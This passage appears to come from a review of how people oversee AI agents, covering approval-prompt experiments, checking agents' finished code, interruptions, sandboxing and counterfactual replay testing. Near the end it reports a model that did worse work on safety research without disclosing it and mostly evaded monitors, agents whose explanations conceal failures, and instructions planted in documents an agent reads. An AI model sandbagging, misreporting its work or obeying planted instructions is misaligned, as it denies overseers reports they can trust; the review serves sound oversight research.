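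Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an AI agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

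An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to support making the check its default, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the testers' low refusal rate is a poor basis for relying on people to read each prompt.

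Yan tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action and blocked only 40%.

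Most of the rules left the decision for later, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. However, Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Most people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed.

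People refused far more bad requests in Yan's and Hossain's experiments, where such requests were common, than in Anthropic's, where each tester saw one. The studies differ in many other ways, but research on complacency would predict this pattern. Experiments full of unsafe requests therefore probably overstate how well people will refuse them at work.

### Checking finished work and interrupting

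An overseer can also let the agent finish and then check the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault but passed the automatic checks, which covered only basic functions. Participants knew about this limit but fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The passed checks were a little like the valve light at Three Mile Island. They accurately showed that the basic functions worked, but participants took them as evidence that the rest of the code did too.

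Knowledge of the task seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A programming course might therefore prepare someone to oversee a coding agent better than a course in using agents would, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not assign anyone to either course.

Seeing the agent fail helped participants only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. In the spacecraft experiments, students kept checking for much longer after an early failure. The coding result rests on very few cases, so it shows only that the habit may not last.

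Interrupting an agent may be more realistic than approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more. According to Blockchain News, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% by their 750th session, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may have learned where to look for problems, or they may give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. The figures do not measure whether the interruptions helped.

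### Where the analogy with a cockpit breaks down

A designer can display an autopilot's mode because the code defines it. A designer can also display an agent's actions, since software can record which files it opened and what it sent. An agent can explain its reasons, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations may not reflect what drove the action, and that agents' reports can conceal failures. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors mostly failed to detect this.

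Displaying an agent's explanations more prominently could therefore increase misplaced trust. It would be safer to build the display around recorded actions and use the explanations to decide what to check. This advice rests partly on an analogy with the direct valve indicators that plants fitted after Three Mile Island. But an overseer cannot tell from recorded actions whether an agent has done less than it could without saying so. To find out, the overseer needs to test the result independently or know the task well enough to judge it.

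Pilots also rarely face tampered instruments, whereas anyone who can get an agent to read a document can plant instructions in it. Developers replace AI models within months, so an overseer's user model goes out of date much sooner than a pilot's.

Other differences make the problem easier. Software interfaces can be changed quickly. Anthropic announced its new default on 7 August 2026 and planned to start introducing it a week later, whereas aircraft manufacturers have left known flaws in autopilot interfaces for decades. Software is also cheap to redesign, which weakens the usual economic argument for training people to cope with a bad interface. Many software actions can be reversed, at least if someone has planned for it. For example, an agent can work on a copy of a file or save an email as a draft. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, which is to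 isolate the agent's tools in a sandbox, away from anything they could damage, though the sandbox takes work to maintain. None of these measures helps once the agent has sent confidential data to a stranger.

The evidence on design is more direct than the evidence on training. Experiments with people overseeing agents show that many approve unsafe requests and miss faults in finished work, and suggest that showing them the relevant facts helps. None of these experiments compared trained overseers with untrained ones. The idea that overseers should practise with agents that fail is based on an analogy with the spacecraft experiments, and the expectation that overseers' skills will fade comes from studies of pilots and other workers.

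Software makes such practice easier to arrange. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated retailer's back office that they could restore to its exact state before any step. They replaced one of an AI agent's actions, let the agent continue five times, and compared the results with five continuations from its original action. This comparison directly tests whether an intervention was better than leaving the agent alone. One proposed correction to a refund reduced the successful continuations from three in five to none.

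The supervisors in these tests were AI models, so the results are limited evidence about people. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the agent's success rate by 45 percentage points when it could choose which step to correct in runs already known to have failed, but by only 31 points when it had to intervene live. An instructor could use the same method with people, letting trainees interrupt an agent and then showing them what would have happened if they hadn't.
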